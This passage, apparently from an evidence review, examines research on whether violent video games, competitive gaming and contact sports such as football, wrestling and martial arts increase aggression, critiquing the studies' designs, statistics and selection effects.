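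The trial is good evidence against a large effect in adults. It can't rule out a small one, because only 77 people completed the eight weeks, or about 25 per group. With groups this small, and scores that correlated at about 0.68 from one session to the next, the difference between two groups' changes has a margin of error of roughly ±0.45 SD, which is too wide to detect an effect of 0.16 SD. Thirty-five hours of play is also far less than years of practice, and the tests gave participants no real opportunity to harm anyone. The story mode of *Grand Theft Auto V* has no human rivals, so the trial provides little evidence about competition.

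Przybylski and Weinstein studied 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds, and fixed their analysis before collecting the data. The teenagers named the games they had played most in the past month and estimated how long they played them. A coder checked whether each game carried the European rating board's label for violence. A parent or other carer rated the teenager's behaviour, so the measures of play and aggression came from different people.

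Violent play correlated with the carers' ratings at 0.078, close to Prescott's adjusted figure. When Przybylski and Weinstein adjusted for gender and for how aggressive the teenagers considered themselves, the association fell to 0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.10. They found no link between violent play and helpfulness either.

The adjustment for temper is the weak point. It correctly removes selection if hot-tempered teenagers choose violent games, but it also removes the effect being studied if years of violent games make teenagers hot-tempered. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reanalyses these data and makes this objection, along with others about the measures. When it recodes how violent the games were and corrects for what it regards as excessive statistical control, the null result becomes a positive association between violent play and aggression.

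The reanalysis closely follows *Media effects research* (Miles-Novelo, 2022), a doctoral dissertation on the same data. Craig Anderson, who co-developed the general aggression model, was one of the dissertation's advisers. The reanalysis's criticism of the aggression measure has some merit, because the carers' questionnaire asks about tantrums, disobedience, lying and stealing as well as fighting and bullying. Its positive result is less of a reversal than it appears, because the unadjusted correlation was already positive. The two analyses differ in whether they treat temper as a cause or a consequence of playing violent games, and a survey taken at a single time can't settle that.

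The British survey also relied on teenagers' estimates of how long they played. *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect* (Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues, 2022) instead used server records from the publishers of *Apex Legends* and *Outriders*. Up to three times over six weeks, 2,580 players used a seven-point scale to rate how often they had felt angry in the previous fortnight. The analysis tested whether players felt angrier than usual in the fortnight after they had played more than usual. The estimated effect was practically zero for both games.

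*Apex Legends* is the more relevant game here, since squads of human players fight until one squad remains, but its estimate is the less precise of the two. The confidence interval allows for an extra hour a day to raise anger by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, which is not trivial. Accurate server records of playing time also don't make up for measuring anger instead of aggression. Only 0.18% of the *Apex Legends* players whom the publisher invited agreed to take part, and about a fifth of those in the analysis were still answering by the third survey. Players whom the game left in a bad mood may have been less likely to respond.

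### The dispute over the Czech teenagers

Comparing people with themselves over a longer period is the best available substitute for random assignment. Lacko and colleagues did this with 3,010 Czech adolescents, aged 11 to 16 at the start, whom they surveyed four times at six-month intervals. The adolescents named up to three games they played most, and the researchers scored each game for violence from 0 to 5, using independent ratings. They then split every measurement into two parts:

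score at one survey = person's own average + departure from that average

Constant traits such as a short temper show up in the averages, and the rest of the analysis uses only the departures:

next departure in aggression = a × current departure in aggression + b × current departure in play + error

If violent games make people more aggressive, b should be positive. A boy whose games are more violent than usual in spring should be more aggressive than usual by autumn.

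For physical aggression, the three standardised estimates of b were −0.02, −0.08 and 0.06, none of them statistically significant. The averages were correlated, at 0.24 for violent play and physical aggression and 0.12 for violent play and verbal aggression. So the more aggressive adolescents played violent games more, but changes in their play did not predict changes in their aggression. The evidence for selection was inconsistent, because a rise in physical aggression came before a rise in violent play at one point in the study and before a fall at another.

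Teng and Bushman (2026), in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects*, reanalysed the data. Brad Bushman is the other author of the general aggression model. Their objections included missing data (only 1,052 adolescents remained at the fourth survey), doubts about the measures, and a model with too many parameters for the data. Their simpler models again showed that people who played more violent games on average were also more aggressive on average. Within individuals, though, the link between violent play and aggression was negative, and more violent play than usual predicted a poorer understanding of other people's feelings later.

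Neither side found that increases in violent play led to increases in aggression in this sample. They disagree about how to interpret the correlation between adolescents' average violent play and their average aggression. Teng and Bushman argue that much of the harm had accumulated before the surveys began, so the effect appears as a stable difference between people. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026), in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, reply that older adolescents, who have played for more years, should then show a different pattern from younger ones, and that neither analysis found this.

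That answer isn't conclusive, because an effect could build up by age 11 and then level off. A worse problem for the midstream argument is that the same correlation between averages would appear if aggressive children chose violent games, so the correlation can't count as evidence of accumulated harm.

In their response, Lacko and colleagues also accuse Teng and Bushman of errors. For example, one participant's games scored 2, 4 and 3 for violence, an average of 3, but the reanalysis used 4. The finding about empathy disappeared when Lacko and colleagues held the effects constant across all the surveys. They admit that a misprint reversed four of their own hypotheses and that some results depend on how they score violent play, but none of the scoring methods they tried consistently supported the general aggression model. They also argue that no result could count against the model if its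 defenders can accommodate positive, null and negative effects. This is a fair criticism of the midstream argument. It applies less to the model itself, which could be clearly tested if its proponents stated in advance how much play should produce how much change, and at what age.

Other studies that track changes within the same people have mixed results. Lacko and colleagues (2024) cite two studies by Teng and co-workers, each with three surveys, in which increases in violent play predicted increases in aggression or bullying. Both relied on adolescents' own ratings of how violent their games were. Lacko and colleagues also cite Kersten and Greitemeyer, who questioned people in 27 sessions and found a coefficient of 0.01 in one study and no significant effect in another.

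Crime statistics can't settle the disagreement. Sceptics often point out that youth violence fell in the United States while video games spread. Bailey (2016), in *Violent Video Games Don't Cause Gamers to Stick More Pins*, describes an open letter by 230 researchers that noted this fall but warned against crediting games for it, since trends in a whole population don't reveal how games affect the individuals who play. Policing, drug markets and much else changed over the same years. If games raised serious violence by a few per cent while other causes cut it by half, the national figures would show only the fall. The trend does rule out a dramatic effect, which few researchers now propose.

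### Competition without the violence

All of these studies would count a cooperative game about killing zombies as violent and a fiercely competitive racing game as nonviolent. Since violent games also tend to be more competitive, some of the 0.06 or 0.08 that researchers attribute to violence may be due to competition. Przybylski and Weinstein say that their null result leaves open whether competition provokes angry reactions.

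Adachi and Willoughby, whose hot-sauce experiments had pointed to competition as the cause of short-term aggression, also looked for a long-term effect. In 2013 they published a study of 1,492 Canadian high-school students surveyed every year from grade 9 to grade 12. The students reported how much they played competitive video games, how much they gambled against other people, and how often they behaved aggressively. Gambling was a useful comparison because a bet between friends is zero-sum but contains no virtual violence. If competition raises aggression, gambling should predict aggression just as competitive gaming does.

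Adachi and Willoughby found that students who played more competitive games or did more competitive gambling were more aggressive in later years than students who had earlier reported the same level of aggression. They also tested whether aggressive students seek out competition, and found that the more aggressive ones later took up more competitive gaming and gambling. They concluded that competition and aggression increase each other.

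A simpler explanation fits equally well. Some students may be more combative than their classmates throughout their teens, and so both compete more and fight more. One year's questionnaire measures this trait imperfectly, so a stable difference between students would produce positive coefficients in both directions even if neither activity caused the other.

Competitive gamblers also differ from their classmates in ways unrelated to competition. They may take more risks, drink more or have rougher friends. Friends may matter a good deal. In *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression*, which followed 980 people, participants' own violent play did not significantly predict their later aggression, but their friends' play did (coefficient 0.09). Friends who compete together could pick up aggression from each other or have become friends because they were already alike.

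The effect is also hard to attribute to competition because Willoughby, Adachi and a colleague had reported in 2012 that violent gaming predicted later aggression in the same students. A student who plays a lot of fighting games counts as a heavy player of both violent and competitive games, so the two findings may partly reflect the same hours of play.

In 2016 Adachi and Willoughby followed 1,132 young adults, aged 19 on average at the start, for four years and reanalysed the high-school data. In both groups competitive play predicted later aggressive feelings, and its link with aggressive behaviour was indirect, through those feelings. This supports a more modest claim, that competitive players report more anger and hostility and that people who report more anger also report more aggression. The near-zero estimate for *Apex Legends* players offers no support for the link between competitive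 play and those feelings, though it concerns changes over weeks rather than years.

The Canadian studies rely entirely on self-reports. A competitive person may be quicker to describe a scuffle as a fight, or prouder of having won it. Ratings by teachers or classmates would help with this problem. Participants also reported how often they pushed or insulted people, but not whether the victims were strangers or mostly rivals from the game or the card table, so it would help to ask about the victims. Researchers could account for stable differences between students without new data, because four yearly surveys are enough for the kind of within-person analysis that Lacko and colleagues ran.

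## Contact sports and violence off the field

American football, rugby, boxing and wrestling all reward players for physically overpowering an opponent, and many children train in them several times a week for years. Unlike someone pressing buttons in *Grand Theft Auto*, these players use force on a real person who is resisting. No other common form of competitive practice comes as close to rewarding people for using force on each other. High-school football players and wrestlers in the United States get into more fights than other boys, but researchers disagree about why.

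### Why a wrestler might fight more

According to social learning theory, people repeat what earns them rewards. A boy who hears a crowd cheer when he knocks down an opponent learns that force works, and he may use it again off the field. If this explains the link between contact sports and violence, boys who train more in those sports should fight more, regardless of who their friends are, and playing tennis should not make boys fight more.

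Selection could produce the same gap even if boys don't learn aggression from the sport. Aggressive boys may be more likely to choose contact sports, and coaches may prefer them. Penn State's *Sports machismo may be cue to male teen violence*, which summarises a study by the sociologist Derek Kreager, suggests that pressure to win makes coaches want aggressive players.

A boy's friends and his standing at school may also matter more than anything he does on the field. Football can make a boy popular, and if his popularity depends on looking tough, he will lose some of it by backing down from a challenge. *Sports Participation, Social Networks, and Sexual Violence Perpetration* describes a theory of violence against women in which male friends make abuse seem legitimate. Researchers have extended this theory to fraternities and sports teams. If friends are the cause, a boy who never plays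 could become more violent by spending time with football players.

Many governments take the opposite view and fund youth sport to prevent crime. Spruit, van Vugt and colleagues (2015), in *Sports Participation and Juvenile Delinquency*, set out the arguments for doing so. The sociologist Travis Hirschi thought people avoid crime when they have ties they could lose, and a place on a team is one such tie. Other writers argue that training keeps young people too busy to get into trouble, or that it teaches self-control. The criminologist Paul Tappan doubted that recreation could take up enough of a child's time or energy to make much difference. None of the arguments for funding youth sport depends on the catharsis hypothesis, so the poor evidence for catharsis doesn't count against them.

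### Fights among American schoolboys

In *Unnecessary roughness*, Kreager (2007) studied 6,397 boys in 120 schools, using data from the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health (Add Health), a large American survey. His outcome was whether a boy got into a serious fight.

| Sport | Type of contest | Is overpowering an opponent part of the game? | Likelihood of a serious fight |
|---|---|---|---|
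| Football | Team | Yes | Over 40% higher than for non-athletes |
| Wrestling | Individual | Yes | 45% higher than for non-wrestlers |
| Basketball | Team | No, though players collide | No increase |
| Baseball | Team | No | No increase |
| Tennis | Individual | No | 35% lower |

These percentages probably refer to odds rather than probabilities, since researchers usually analyse yes-or-no outcomes that way, and the difference matters when an event is common. Kreager's analysis predicted about a 37% chance of a serious fight for boys with no football-playing friends, which gives odds of 0.37/0.63, or about 0.59. Odds 40% higher would be 0.82, or a 45% chance. On that reading, football is associated with about eight more fighters in every hundred boys. If the 40% applied to the probability instead, the increase would be about fifteen.

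These figures would also include fights that a boy didn't start. A football player with a reputation for toughness, for example, may attract challengers and fight only to defend himself.

Kreager found that boys whose friends all played football had a predicted 45% chance of a serious fight. That was more than 8 percentage points higher than for similar boys with no football-playing friends, and almost 20 points higher than for boys whose friends all played tennis. Differences in boys' friends explained the direct association between playing football and fighting. This is some evidence against the idea that tackling itself teaches violence, because if it did, players should be more likely to fight even if none of their friends play.

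Playing football may still lead to fights through the friendships most boys make when they join a team. Taking a boy off the team might then keep him out of trouble, even though tackling hadn't taught him to be aggressive. The number of football-playing friends a boy has may also partly measure his commitment, since a boy who trains hardest probably spends most of his time with teammates. And, as with gamers and their friends, the boys may have been alike before they became friends.

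### Who takes up rough sports

Kreager considered selection by looking at reports of earlier fights, and Live Science's *Bad Sports Behavior Starts in Youth* reports that his comparison groups included boys who had been violent before they played sport. But, as in the video-game studies, adjusting for boys' self-reported aggression removes only part of the selection.

The tennis result gives a rough idea of how much selection might remain. Tennis probably attracts boys from families and neighbourhoods where fights are rare, since it is hard to see how playing it could make a boy a third less likely to fight. If the figures are odds, wrestling is associated with an increase by a factor of 1.45, and tennis with a decrease by a factor of about 1.54. So if selection can explain why tennis players fight less, selection of similar strength in the other direction could explain why wrestlers fight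 more.

Coaches could select aggressive boys without meaning to. *Aggressive-Antisocial Boys Develop Into Physically Strong Young Men* tracked the upper-body strength of two groups of children through adolescence. The finding in its title suggests that aggression often comes before strength. Researchers had usually assumed that strength makes young men more aggressive because they have more to gain from fighting. If aggression does often come first, a coach who picks the strongest 16-year-olds will also pick a disproportionate number of boys who were already aggressive as children.

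Comparing siblings can remove some of these differences. *Exploring the Relationship between Violent Behavior and Participation in Football during Adolescence* (Beaver, Barnes and Boutwell, 2016) used sibling pairs from Add Health. In studies of this kind, if one sibling's football predicts the other's violence more strongly in pairs who share more of their genes, some of the same genes probably influence both football and violence. Beaver and colleagues attributed 54% of the link between the two to genes and 46% to experiences that siblings don't share. They concluded that football appeared to increase violence even after they controlled for genetic influences.

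That conclusion is stronger than the estimates support. Experiences that siblings don't share include training, but also different friends, different teachers and a bad year that only one of them had. The split also fits poorly with a simple effect of playing football. Beaver and colleagues estimated that genes account for 85% of the variance in playing football and 62% of the variance in violence. If the link existed only because football caused violence, it would split the way football does, with 85% due to genes and 15% to individual experience. If it existed only because violent boys took up football, it would split the way violence does, roughly 62% and 38%. The actual split of 54% and 46% is closer to the second pattern. Estimates like these are imprecise, though, and a rough group of friends who influenced only one brother would also increase the share due to individual experience.

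A Norwegian study found no sign of selection, according to Vertonghen and Theeboom's *The social-psychological outcomes of martial arts practise among youth* (2010). Inger Endresen and Dan Olweus followed 477 boys for two years and reported in 2005 that those who took part in "power sports", meaning boxing, weightlifting, wrestling and martial arts such as judo and karate, became more antisocial outside sport. They blamed both the sports and the "macho" culture of the clubs.

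This is better evidence than a comparison at a single time, but something else may have changed in the boys' lives when they took up the sport. A boy who has just made rougher friends, for example, may follow them into a boxing club.

Critics cited by Vertonghen and Theeboom questioned the study's home-made questionnaire and its lack of information about how the coaches taught. They also objected to combining such different sports. This last objection matters most for competitive practice, because weightlifters have no physical contact with their opponents. If they became as antisocial as the boxers, the gym's atmosphere would be a more likely cause than the practice of hitting people.

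### Players who stayed and players who left

If practice makes people violent, those who play longest should be the most violent. Emily Nothnagle and Chris Knoester examined the sporting histories of 3,849 American adults who answered an online survey between autumn 2018 and spring 2019 (Ohio State University, *Participating in heavy-contact youth sports, dropping out of sports linked to acts*, 2026). About 17% said they had ever committed an act of violence, most often a physical fight or hurting someone badly enough that the person needed medical care, and only 3% said they had done so in the past year.

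People who had regularly played a heavy-contact sport while growing up were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have ever been violent. Nearly 30% of the sample had played one. If the gap were a simple difference between the two groups' rates, about 23% of heavy-contact players and 15% of everyone else would have been violent. The relative difference would be large, but more than three-quarters of the players would still never have been violent off the field.

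The results for people who kept playing and people who quit don't fit the idea that practice makes players more violent over time. People who had played organised sport and dropped out were 5 percentage points more likely to have been violent than people who had never played, while those who had kept playing did not differ significantly from people who had never played. However, these comparisons cover every organised sport, so they don't separate contact sports such as boxing from non-contact sports such as swimming. Some people may also have dropped out because they were already getting into trouble, since coaches throw boys off teams for fighting.

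The difference between stayers and leavers may also be less clear. According to Ohio State University, people who had ever played organised sport were 7 points more likely to have been violent than people who had not. If leavers were 5 points more likely and stayers hardly differed from non-players, the average for all players could not reach 7. Either the estimate for stayers was sizeable but too imprecise to be significant, or the figures come from analyses that adjusted for different things. Most players eventually dropped out, so the estimate for stayers was based on fewer people.

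The survey also asked about people's whole lives, so it can't establish whether the sport or the violence came first. Suppose one man got into a fight at 9 and took up football at 12, another took up football at 12 and got into a fight at 16, and a third played football from 12 to 15 and got into a fight at 30. All three would report that they had regularly played a heavy-contact sport and had at some time been violent, but football could not have caused the first man's fight and probably had little to do with the third's.

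A man who thinks of himself as tough may also more readily recall both his football and his fights, which would link the two in the data even if neither led to the other. Men play more heavy-contact sport than women and commit more violence, so the 8-point gap depends on how well the analysis adjusted for sex. Asking people how old they were at each event would help establish which came first, but not why they took up the sport.

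### Is it the competing or the force?

In Kreager's data, tennis players fought less than boys who played no sport, though tennis is as much a contest as wrestling. Basketball and baseball players fought no more than non-athletes, though they also compete hard and, as Kreager notes, their sports bring status. So neither competing nor being a popular athlete seems enough to make boys violent. The link between fighting and football or wrestling has to do with physical force, or with the kind of boys and culture that go with it.

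Outside Kreager's study, the contrast between contact and non-contact sports is much weaker. Spruit and colleagues combined 51 studies of sport and juvenile delinquency, covering 132,366 adolescents. Delinquency had a correlation of 0.031 with contact sports and 0.009 with non-contact sports, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only nine studies allowed the comparison, and they measured lawbreaking, which includes shoplifting and vandalism. The review excluded studies that measured only aggression, so it could miss an increase in ordinary scuffles.

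Studies that measure outcomes closer to aggression are no clearer. *Sports participation and psychosocial health* followed 487 children and found no significant difference in outward behaviour problems between those in contact sports and those in other sports. Conway, Todaro and colleagues (2024), in *Athletes and aggression*, reviewed 38 studies that used validated measures of aggression outside sport. Of the 15 that compared athletes with non-athletes, six found no difference and the other nine had mixed results.

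Even experiments, where researchers decide who plays, leave it unclear whether contact and non-contact sports affect aggression differently. *Effects of sports intervention on aggression in children and adolescents* found that non-contact programmes reduced aggression by 0.65 SD (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 1.17). High-contact programmes reduced it by 0.15 SD, with an interval from a reduction of 0.55 to an increase of 0.25. The difference of 0.50 SD has a margin of error of about 0.66 SD, so chance could easily explain it.

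The two groups also differed in more than contact. The high-contact programmes included recreational soccer, judo and play fighting. The non-contact ones included an Israeli after-school scheme with two hours of martial arts a week, and yoga. Yoga has no opponents, so a drop in a child's aggression after ten sessions of it is not evidence that competing without force is harmless. Only some of the studies assigned children at random, and none ran for longer than a year. Programmes that lasted less than six months reduced aggression by 0.99 SD on average, while longer ones made almost no difference (0.08 SD). The early benefit may wear off, or the shorter studies may have been less rigorous.

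Even the average benefit is uncertain. A later review, *Impact of sports interventions on aggressive behavior among adolescents* (2025), included all nine of the studies behind these aggression figures and added one on water gymnastics. It found a larger average reduction, 0.46 SD, but its more cautious method of calculating uncertainty gave an interval from a reduction of 1.16 SD to an increase of 0.24 SD. It therefore concluded that sport had no significant effect on aggression, and it found no significant effect for either contact or non-contact sports.

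No study published by 2026 appears to isolate the effect of practising physical force. The experiments compare whole programmes, and the sibling study can't separate the effect of training from the influence of teammates. A better test would randomly assign children to tackle football or flag football, in which players pull a strip of cloth from an opponent's belt instead of knocking him down. The same coaches would train both groups. A year later, teachers who didn't know which game each child had played would report on fights at school. If the tackle group fought more, practising force would be the likely cause.

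### Does sport keep people out of trouble?

Some comparisons support the view that sport, even contact sport, restrains violence. *Competitive athletes exhibit lower off-field aggression and enhanced brain connectivity* (Dolan, 2025) compared 84 Chinese university football and rugby players, who averaged nearly seven years of competitive experience, with 106 students who didn't play organised sport. The players rated themselves as less physically aggressive, less angry and less hostile. They may have learned to control themselves, as the researchers suggest. But students with poor self-control may never have made the team, or may have left it years earlier, and the researchers questioned everyone only once, so they couldn't separate these explanations.

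Evidence from younger boys has the advantage of measuring participation in sport before the behaviour it might affect. HealthDay's *Want to avoid having a troublesome teen* (2025) describes a study in which boys who consistently played organised sport between the ages of 6 and 10 later showed fewer signs of oppositional defiant disorder, a pattern of angry and defiant behaviour. Selection is a problem here too, because boys who are already defiant are unlikely to keep attending training for four years.

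Across all the studies that Spruit and colleagues combined, sport and delinquency were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.005. In studies that followed adolescents over time, however, athletes were slightly more delinquent than non-athletes, with a correlation of 0.074. If the two groups were equal in size, that would be a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations, roughly as small as the disputed effect of violent video games. Spruit and colleagues suggest that good and bad influences may cancel each other out. If so, the average could include some wrestling clubs that increase delinquency and others that reduce it.

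Anthropologists have looked for the same pattern in whole societies. In 1973 Richard Sipes compared ten warlike and ten peaceful societies to test whether combative sports provide a harmless outlet for aggression. If they did, combative sports should have been less common in the warlike societies. Sipes found them in nine of the warlike societies but only two of the peaceful ones. Deaner and Smith cite this result alongside later research that linked combative games to higher homicide rates.

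Chance would produce a split at least that lopsided in the same direction only about three times in a thousand, but this calculation assumes that the 20 societies are independent. Neighbouring peoples copy each other's games and get drawn into each other's wars, so there may be fewer than 20 separate cases. The comparison also does not show whether the people who wrestled were the ones who killed. *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* (2004), a review of cross-cultural research, suggests that war may be the root cause, because parents in warlike societies train their sons to be aggressive, and homicide and assault may be unintended results. Wrestling could be part of that training, in which case war would explain the sport too. Sipes's comparison is therefore better evidence that sport is not an outlet for aggression than that sport causes violence.

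The best natural experiment on sport and crime involves American women. In 1972 a federal law, Title IX, banned sex discrimination in schools that received federal money, and schools responded by creating girls' teams. The share of girls who played high-school sport rose from 1 in 27 in 1971 to 1 in 4 in 1978. The law had more effect in states where many boys already played, because schools there had to create more places for girls to catch up. In *More Sports, Less Crime*, McNichols, Sabia and Kumpas (2020) tested whether later arrests fell more in those states among women young enough to have been at school under the new law.

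An earlier version of *Did Expanding Sports Opportunities for Women Reduce Crime* estimated that an increase of 10 percentage points in girls' sports participation led to about one fewer arrest per 1,000 women aged 25 to 39, with arrests falling for both violent and property offences. The version published in 2024 puts the reduction at about 0.5 arrests per 1,000 for serious offences. The increase adds 100 players per 1,000 girls, so if the whole benefit went to them, the published estimate would mean about five fewer arrests per 1,000 added players.

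This is good evidence that years of school competition don't generally make women more likely to commit crimes, because the law created the teams whether or not the girls in a given state were unusually peaceful. The benefit may have little to do with what happened during matches, since earlier research had found that Title IX also led more women to go to college and take jobs. It is weaker evidence about boys who tackle each other, because Title IX expanded sports such as soccer, while wrestling became less common.

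## Separate rules for the contest and for life outside it

Most football players and wrestlers don't attack people off the field, even though their sports reward them several times a week for using force. One explanation is that practice teaches them where force is allowed as well as how to use it. Spectators applaud a boy for flattening an opponent, but his school suspends him for flattening a classmate. After a few seasons he has learnt both rules and can tell which one applies from cues such as the pitch, the kit and the whistle. Psychologists call this kind of learning discrimination. It would limit the spread of aggressive scripts that the general aggression model predicts, because players would learn each script together with the setting in which it is allowed.

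In sport, the boundary between the contest and life outside it is easy to see, because a match has lines around it and a fixed end. A boxer in the ring has agreed to let his opponent hit him, unlike a stranger in a bar. Rules limit the harm, and because a referee enforces them, players can try to win without constantly asking what would be fair to the other side. A player might therefore put zero or negative weight on an opponent's payoff during a match and return to her usual weight afterwards. If people compete in this way, years of practice need not change their disposition.

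### Game reasoning

The psychologists Brenda Bredemeier and David Shields used the term "game reasoning" for the self-centred way people think about moral questions in sport. They called its separation from everyday thinking "bracketed morality", because players set aside their ordinary morality until the game is over.

In *Divergence in Moral Reasoning About Sport and Everyday Life* (1984), Bredemeier and Shields asked 120 high-school and college basketball players, swimmers and non-athletes about hypothetical dilemmas in sport and in daily life. A sport dilemma might be whether to obey a coach who orders a player to injure an opponent. They scored the reasons people gave, with lower scores for considering only one's own interests and higher scores for looking for a solution fair to everyone.

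Both athletes and non-athletes tended to reason more selfishly about sport than about daily life. So people don't need years of training to learn that different moral rules apply in games. They may learn it on the playground or from watching television. Bredemeier later studied children aged 10 to 13 at a summer sports camp and found this difference only among the older ones, which suggests that children learn the distinction around the start of adolescence.

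Competition may still affect everyday morality even if athletes reason differently about sport and daily life. In *Moral Growth Among Athletes and Nonathletes* (1986), Bredemeier and Shields compared 30 college basketball players with 10 non-athletes. Kavussanu and Ntoumanis, in *Participation in Sport and Moral Functioning* (2003), report that the players reasoned less maturely about both sport and daily life. If the players had used their game reasoning only in games, only their answers about sport should have differed from the non-athletes'. But high-school basketball players did not differ from other pupils, and the 20 college swimmers whom Bredemeier and Shields added did not differ from the non-athletes.

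These comparisons include too few people to support firm conclusions. With ten non-athletes, the difference between them and the swimmers has a margin of error of about 0.8 SD, so the study could have missed a large effect. *Sports and Character Development* (Bredemeier and Shields, 2006) also notes that the comparisons did not control for grades, and that recruited athletes enter college with lower test scores on average. This matters because students who are better at explaining themselves may get higher scores for moral reasoning.

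Later research is mixed. A study that followed 631 cadets at the US Military Academy found that sport, especially intercollegiate team sport, lowered their moral reasoning. Bredemeier and Shields regard this as the best evidence of harm, but they doubt the questionnaire it used. In *Moral Reasoning in Athlete Populations*, a summary of 30 years of their own testing, Stoll and Beller report that moral reasoning worsens the longer people stay in athletics. Other researchers found no difference in moral reasoning between athletes and non-athletes among 540 Arizona high-school students. All these studies measured how people reason, and someone who gives selfish reasons in an interview may never act aggressively.

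### The same players on the pitch and in class

In *Bracketed Morality Revisited* (2013), Maria Kavussanu and her colleagues asked two samples of student athletes, with 331 and 372 people, how often they helped or mistreated others in sport and at university. The athletes reported more antisocial behaviour towards opponents than towards fellow students. But in most cases their behaviour in the two settings was highly correlated, so those who behaved worse in sport also tended to behave worse at university.

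*Bracketed Morality in Adolescent Football Players* (Kavussanu and Ring, 2021) repeated the comparison with teenagers in two studies. Players rated how often they did various things in football and, separately, at school, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). The school version replaced "teammate" or "opponent" with "classmate". The table gives the football score minus the school score.

| Behaviour | 190 boys | 602 boys and girls |
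|---|---|---|
| Encouraging teammates | +0.52 | +0.23 |
| Helping opponents | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Abusing or criticising teammates | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| Antisocial acts towards opponents | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.13 |

The gap of 0.13 for antisocial acts is only about 0.15 SD. Among girls it was about 0.16 at every age, but among boys it changed with age. Boys of 12 behaved slightly better towards opponents than towards classmates (−0.16), while boys of 18 behaved clearly worse towards opponents (+0.44). The scale counts distracting an opponent and deliberately breaking the rules as well as trying to injure someone, so it measures more than aggression.

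A difference in average behaviour and a high correlation can easily occur together. Suppose three students score 1, 2 and 3 for antisocial behaviour at university, and 2, 3 and 4 in sport. Everyone behaves worse in sport, by exactly one point, but the correlation is perfect because the students stay in the same order. In general,

conduct at university = personal level + error

conduct in sport = personal level + shift for sport + error

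The shift produces the difference in averages, and differences in people's personal levels produce the correlation. Filling in two nearly identical questionnaires in one sitting probably also raises the correlation, because people who like to appear well behaved will answer both with that in mind.

Neither result shows whether competition has changed anyone. If ten years of sport had raised every student's personal level by half a point, the students would behave worse everywhere, but the gap between the settings and the correlation would stay the same. So a high correlation isn't evidence of carry-over, and a gap isn't evidence that the effects of sport stay inside the game.

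A more useful test is whether people who have competed for longer behave worse outside sport. Among the 190 boys, years of football correlated at 0.20 with antisocial acts towards opponents and at −0.10 (not significantly different from zero) with the same acts towards classmates. This fits the idea that players learn to behave more roughly only in football. However, older boys have also played for longer, and adjusting for age lowers the 0.20 to about 0.14. In the larger sample, both correlations were almost zero (0.01 and 0.02). Neither sample suggests that long practice makes teenagers treat classmates worse, although badly behaved boys may have left football before the survey.

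Players may also behave worse in sport because they find excuses for it there. Psychologists call this moral disengagement, and Kavussanu and Ring measured it with statements such as "Insults among players do not really hurt anyone". *Not Just a (Morally) Dumb Jock* treats it as a separate explanation from bracketed morality, an alternative moral code. The distinction matters for carry-over because a rule that allows shoving only during a match doesn't apply in a school corridor, but a boy who has learnt to tell himself that insults are harmless can do so anywhere. Disengagement was slightly higher in football than at school, which explained only about 0.03 of the 0.13-point gap. In both settings, though, disengagement correlated at 0.68 with antisocial behaviour.

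### Taekwondo with and without its ethics

If people learn when force is acceptable, students who are taught the same kicks with different rules should behave differently. Trulson (1986), in *Martial Arts Training*, tested this on 34 American boys aged 13 to 17. Their parents had referred them to taekwondo clubs, and their scores on the MMPI, a personality inventory, fitted the profile of juvenile delinquents. Trulson divided the boys into three classes matched on age, test scores and social background. Each class met for an hour three times a week for six months.

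The same man taught three classes. One learnt traditional taekwondo. Its sessions began and ended with meditation, and in between the students heard a short lecture on respect, patience and responsibility, then practised kicks, punches, set sequences of movements and sparring. Students of traditional taekwondo also sign a pledge to use their skills only to defend themselves, their family, the weak or their country. The second class learnt a "modern" version, which consisted of a warm-up, sparring and self-defence. The third, the control class, played basketball and football and went jogging.

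| Class | Boys | Aggressiveness (3.9 before) | Responsibility (5.2 before, national norm 10.4) | MMPI profile afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional taekwondo | 15 | 1.7 | 15.0 | Normal |
| Sparring and self-defence | 11 | 7.2 | 5.0 | More delinquent than before |
| Ball games and jogging | 9 | 3.1 | 6.0 | Little change |

The fall in the traditional class and the rise in the sparring class were statistically significant, but the small fall in the control class was not. More than a year later, Trulson retested four boys from the traditional class and found none of them delinquent. Four from the sparring class and two from the control class were still delinquent.

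These are startling results for about 78 hours of training, and there are good reasons to doubt them. Trulson did not assign the boys at random. The three classes add up to 35 boys, but he says 34 took part. The boys came from clubs in several states, yet one instructor apparently taught all of them three times a week, and Trulson doesn't explain how. The instructor also knew which class was which, and may have taught the traditional class with more conviction.

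The outcome measures are another weakness. The tester didn't know which class each boy had attended, but the boys knew whether they had heard six months of lectures on responsibility. The boys who heard the lectures scored far above the average American schoolboy for responsibility, self-esteem and conventional values. Some may have become more responsible, but they may also have learnt which answers adults like. They had a motive to give those answers, because the researchers had falsely threatened to report them to the juvenile authorities if they dropped out. The tester also interviewed the parents, which could have helped to check the boys' answers, but Trulson reports nothing from those interviews.

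Even if the scores are accurate, they don't isolate the effect of the ethical teaching. The traditional class also had meditation and set sequences, which left less time for sparring. The sparring class could have become more aggressive because nobody taught them restraint or because they spent more of each hour fighting. The boys in the control class played competitive ball games for six months without becoming more aggressive, which suggests that competition alone wasn't the cause.

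### Later trials of martial arts

Research since Trulson hasn't shown a consistent benefit. *Martial arts training shows promise in reducing aggressive tendencies in youth* (Dolan, 2017) describes a meta-analysis of twelve studies, with 507 participants aged 6 to 18, which suggested that martial arts could reduce aggression. *Martial arts training and aggressive behavior in children and adolescents* (Deng, Ma and Luo, 2026) reviewed eleven studies with 1,352 participants and found no consistent increase or decrease in aggression. Of the six studies that included judo, two reported more aggression afterwards, two less and two no change.

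Only two of the eleven studies assigned children at random. In Hong Kong, Fung and Lee gave 298 primary-school pupils ten weekly 90-minute sessions and found that Chinese martial arts combined with moral and philosophical teaching reduced aggression. Deng and colleagues rated this trial at high risk of bias, partly because of how it handled pupils who dropped out. In Australia, Moore and colleagues offered 243 pupils aged 12 to 14 ten hour-long taekwondo sessions and found no significant improvement in aggression. Ten hours may be too few to reduce aggression, although the Hong Kong programme was only five hours longer.

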